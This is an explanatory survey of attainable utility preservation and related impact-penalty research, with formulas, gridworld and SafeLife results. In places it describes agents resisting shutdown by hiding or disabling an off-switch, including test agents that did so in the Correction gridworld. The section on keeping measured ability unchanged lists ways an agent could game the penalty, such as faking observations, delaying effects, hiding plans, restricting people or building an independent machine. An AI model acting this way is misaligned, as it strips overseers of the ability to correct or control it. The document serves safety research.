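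In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner studies an agent that learns its true objective only at a later time step. Until then, the agent does best by trading off the reward it has been given against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, makes an agent pay for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Turner proposed it in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, adapted it to Markov decision processes. The method has five steps:

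1. The designer chooses a main reward function R for the task and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ. The set doesn't have to include the correct reward function.
2. The agent learns the optimal Q-values Qᵢ for each auxiliary reward function.
3. It compares each action a with doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the absolute differences:

   Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

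4. It divides the penalty by its total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

   Scale(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

5. It subtracts the result, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda), from the main reward:

   R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent then looks for the policy with the highest discounted sum of R_AUP. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects that R is wrong.

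If the auxiliary reward functions depend only on the state and are sampled from a distribution D, the average difference in step 3 estimates γ times the attainable utility distance between where the agent will be after the action and where it will be after doing nothing.

The original fork has no way of doing nothing at state 1, so suppose we add an action that keeps the agent there. With γ = 1/2 and the three indicators as auxiliary reward functions, the Q-values at state 1 are:

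| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Move to state 2 | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in state 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Be in state 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Be in state 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The penalty is 2 and the scale is 3, so moving to state 2 reduces the agent's reward by 2λ/3. If the main goal is to be in state 2, the later rewards are worth 1 at the start. The agent's actions in state 2 have no effect, so it receives no more penalties. Moving is therefore worth 1 − 2λ/3 and staying is worth 0, so the agent moves only if λ is below 3/2.

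Because the penalty is divided by the scale, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten has no effect, though multiplying just one of them still gives that goal more weight. Adding a constant does have an effect. If we add 1 to every auxiliary reward in the example, the penalty is still 2, but the scale rises from 3 to 9, so the scaled penalty for moving falls from 2λ/3 to 2λ/9. Turner and colleagues can avoid this by dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead. The 2018 post did this, using making a single paperclip as the reference action.

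### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues argue for penalising an agent when it becomes more capable, even though a capable agent could also do better at the correct goal, because people must still be able to correct its goal. Suppose an agent expects someone to switch it off unless it hides. If it does nothing, its attainable utility for every auxiliary goal drops to zero, whereas hiding keeps it high. A penalty for losses alone would let the agent hide without penalty, because hiding only improves its prospects compared with doing nothing.

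With absolute differences, hiding incurs a large penalty. Switching itself off when nobody else was going to also incurs a large penalty, because that lowers the same values. The agent therefore has an incentive to leave the decision to people. This incentive may not be enough if λ is too low or the main reward for avoiding shutdown is large enough.

The argument about future tasks doesn't by itself justify penalising gains, because an agent that will later receive a different objective does better if it becomes more able to achieve many tasks. A separate reason to penalise gains is to protect against an agent that uses its new abilities to resist correction, but the penalty also discourages harmless improvements.

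### What the agent's actions are compared with

The size of the penalty depends on the comparison, or baseline. Turner and colleagues consider three:

| Baseline | What the agent compares its situation with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were at the beginning | It pays for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands |
| Inaction | How things would be if it had never acted | It may undo its own good work |
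| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it did nothing now | It can miss delayed effects |

Comparing outcomes with inaction causes a problem when a robot earns a reward for saving a vase from disposal. If the robot had never acted, the vase would be gone, so an intact vase counts as a change at every later step. The robot can collect its reward and then throw the vase away to stop the penalties. Stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, penalizes the robot only once, for saving the vase, and not for leaving it alone afterwards.

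AUP normally uses stepwise inaction, but looking only one step ahead can miss an important change. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately changes the Q-value by only 1. If disabling the switch were instead compared with being switched off, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. Predicting several steps of inaction after each option before comparing the auxiliary values fixes this, but it requires a model of the environment.

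Doing nothing isn't always safe. If a driverless car is on a bend, keeping the wheel still could take it off the road. Steering would preserve far more ability than the baseline of doing nothing, so AUP would penalise it heavily. The formula doesn't identify a sensible default action, so someone has to choose one, such as braking gently.

### Random goals in small gridworlds

AUP would be of little practical use if it needed every possible reward function. Turner and colleagues tested whether a small random sample was enough, using five gridworlds with different side effects:

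- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- Correction: disabling an off-switch
- Offset: saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and then putting it back on
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person

In each trial, they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions that gave every state an independent reward between 0 and 1. They set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. A version called model-free AUP learned from experience alone, exploring at random for 4,000 episodes and mostly following its current policy for another 2,000. The full version used the same learned auxiliary values but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment.

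They compared these agents with an ordinary learner, a relative reachability agent and three altered versions of AUP. "Yes" means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome:

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
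| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary learner | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In Correction, the agent couldn't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to leave the task unfinished. Model-free AUP disabled the switch because it compared only one step of inaction. The version that penalised only decreases in auxiliary value also disabled it, because staying on didn't cause any. In Offset, the agents with an inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt, as expected from the argument about baselines.

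The abstract of another version of the paper, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), describes AUP as matching or outperforming relative reachability. But Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The comparison therefore supports those two design choices more than it supports using random goals instead of reachability.

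The results also depended on γ and λ. A low γ led to large penalties for ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. A small λ allowed side effects in Options. With λ above 1, the agent never finished a task by reaching the goal. Finishing ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the reward was 1 − λ, which is negative.

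Five random reward functions were enough for good results in Options, which general sampling theory doesn't explain. If we multiply the distance by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1, Turner's sampling bound guarantees that 30 functions estimate the penalty for one action to within about 0.25, with 95% probability. With five functions, the guaranteed margin at the same probability is about 0.61.

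Turner and colleagues favour the explanation that optimal values for different goals are correlated. Pushing a crate into a corner permanently rules out many states, so it affects almost every random goal and counts as an objective impact in Turner's sense. Using absolute differences also helps. In the fork, moving to state 2 is good for one goal and bad for another, but either goal alone is enough to detect the change.

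A sample of auxiliary reward functions can still miss a loss in what the agent can achieve. In the fork where the agent can stay in state 1, the reward function (1, 1, 0) has an optimal value of 2 at both state 1 and state 2. If it were the only auxiliary function, moving to state 2 would incur no penalty, even though the agent could never reach state 3 afterwards. In more realistic environments, random reward functions may also depend on details that nobody cares about, such as the arrangement of air molecules. The gridworlds had only dozens of states, and each test contained one side effect that its designers had chosen in advance.

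### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested a much harder case in 2020 with SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell in a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread. SafeLife adds an agent that can move and create or destroy cells. Its environments have billions of states, far too many for a table of Q-values.

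The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in target areas or for removing red ones. The experimenters measured side effects by the damage to green patterns, which did not affect the agent's reward. They compared the green cells at the end of each episode with the green cells that would have been there without the agent. A score of 0 was perfect, and disturbing one pattern typically added about 4.

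Turner and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, instead of drawing a reward for every state. They trained it on 100,000 steps of random exploration. It compressed each observation to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on the main reward minus the AUP penalty, which had no scaling term, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

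The main comparison was with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning method, with no penalty. Another agent used PPO with a penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state. For most tasks, the experimenters generated four sets of eight environments and trained agents from several random starting points on each set.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Agent penalised for changed cells, compared with AUP |
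|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | Higher | 28% | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells, easy | Similar | About 75% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but it had the fewest of any method in only some of them. Penalising changed cells protected patterns well when they would otherwise have stayed the same, but failed in the last task, where cells kept changing on their own. This method also penalised moving a crate that the agent could later put back, which AUP penalised very little.

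Those results came from the environments in which the agents had trained. In a separate test on the easy creation task, Turner and colleagues generated a new environment for every episode. AUP could still reduce side effects substantially without losing reward, but it needed an autoencoder that kept 16 numbers instead of one.

The experiments are weaker evidence that one goal can represent the whole landscape. Agents with four or eight auxiliary reward functions did poorly, though adding more functions should have made the penalty more reliable if they worked as a random sample. This surprised Turner and colleagues, since additional functions had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. They also found that rewards based on more of the autoencoder's numbers were harder to learn, which may have made the Q-values less accurate.

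The auxiliary reward came from an autoencoder trained on typical observations, so it wasn't arbitrary either. When Turner and colleagues replaced it with a random weighted sum of a simplified image, side effects fell by 48% in the last task but only slightly in the others. AUP also learned faster than PPO in some tasks, so the penalty may have guided learning in a way that has little to do with preserving ability. They raise this possibility but didn't test it separately. They add that some environments have no action for doing nothing, and that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect its effects on distant places.

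### Keeping the measured ability unchanged

A capable agent might look for ways to reduce the penalty without reducing its impact. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several that people had already found:

- The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing. For auxiliary goals, the device shows it observations that keep the attainable utility the same, while the agent pursues its main goal without restriction.
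- It takes early steps to cancel a penalty that a later part of its plan would cause.
- It delays the effects of its actions until after the period that the penalty covers.
- It hides its plans or restricts people so that they don't react in ways that would count as impact.

The device works because the 2018 utility functions depend on what the agent observes, so controlling the observations is enough. More generally, an agent can create abilities that it can't use itself. Suppose its attainable utility for each auxiliary goal is 10 if it does nothing, and would be 30 if it built a powerful machine that obeyed it. If it instead builds a machine that pursues only the main goal and ignores all further commands, its attainable utilities might stay at 10. The final change in measured ability would be zero, even though a powerful machine would be pursuing a possibly mistaken goal. The agent would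 have to avoid gaining control of the machine at any point while building it, because AUP also penalises temporary gains.

Turner proposed deterring steps that only disguise an impact by penalising any action that doesn't make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He expected this to work if actions were fine-grained enough, but didn't prove it, and he conceded that the rule might be too strict.

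Turner also suggested using the agent's main goal as the only auxiliary goal, so that the agent would earn reward without becoming more able to earn it. This would penalise building the independent machine, because the machine greatly increases how much of the main goal gets done. When he finished his sequence on impact, he gave a 65% probability that penalising increases in a superhuman agent's ability to achieve its own goal was better than penalising increases in its ability to achieve other goals.

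### Other people's abilities

AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve, although its purpose is to protect what people care about. In 2018, Turner considered measuring humanity's attainable utilities instead. He decided that this was too complicated and that measuring the agent's own ability led to better behaviour, for example by discouraging the agent from resisting shutdown.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that an action can leave the agent's abilities intact while harming someone else's. If an agent walks off with the only key to a workshop, it can still enter, but nobody else can. They therefore reward the agent for what others will be able to achieve once it has finished. When the agent reaches a final state s′, its reward is

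α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × [ sum over V of P(V) × V(s′) ]

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, and each V is a possible value function for someone who acts later, with probability P(V). The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ determine how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's prospects. When α₂ = 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

This formula rewards an agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. A designer who wants only to prevent harm can replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and its value at the start, so that improvements earn nothing extra. Another version uses the lowest value among the possible value functions, which protects whoever would be worst off.

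Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their approach in a gridworld where agents collect tools and materials to make a box. In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time and shared a single key. The second followed a fixed policy, and the first added α₂ times the second's reward to its own at every step. Since every step had a cost, all the totals are negative:

| Value of α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
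|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so the first agent does this only if it values the second's reward more than its own.

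Unlike AUP, the method needs a distribution over other people's value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic one. People's rewards may also have different scales, which brings back the problem of weighing goals against one another. The version that counts others' prospects only at the end can give an agent a reason never to finish, because by not finishing the agent can avoid the penalty for any harm it has done.

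### Later assessments

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list three limitations of the original AUP: it requires optimal Q-functions for the auxiliary goals, has no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and offers no formal guarantee about how often violations occur. Their alternative replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts λ based on observed losses.

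At the end of his sequence, Turner gave a 65% probability that some version of AUP would solve side-effect problems for an extremely wide class of real-world tasks, for agents less capable than humans. He gave only a 25% probability that a simple formula exists that would prevent catastrophes in general.

Turner has since moved to other research. His MATS profile describes him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and lists AUP among his past work. In a retrospective on his research, he writes that the work on low impact "has not yet mattered" for artificial general intelligence. He thinks AUP might still help train agents based on language models to check with people before taking high-impact actions, but also that asking them to check in may be enough.
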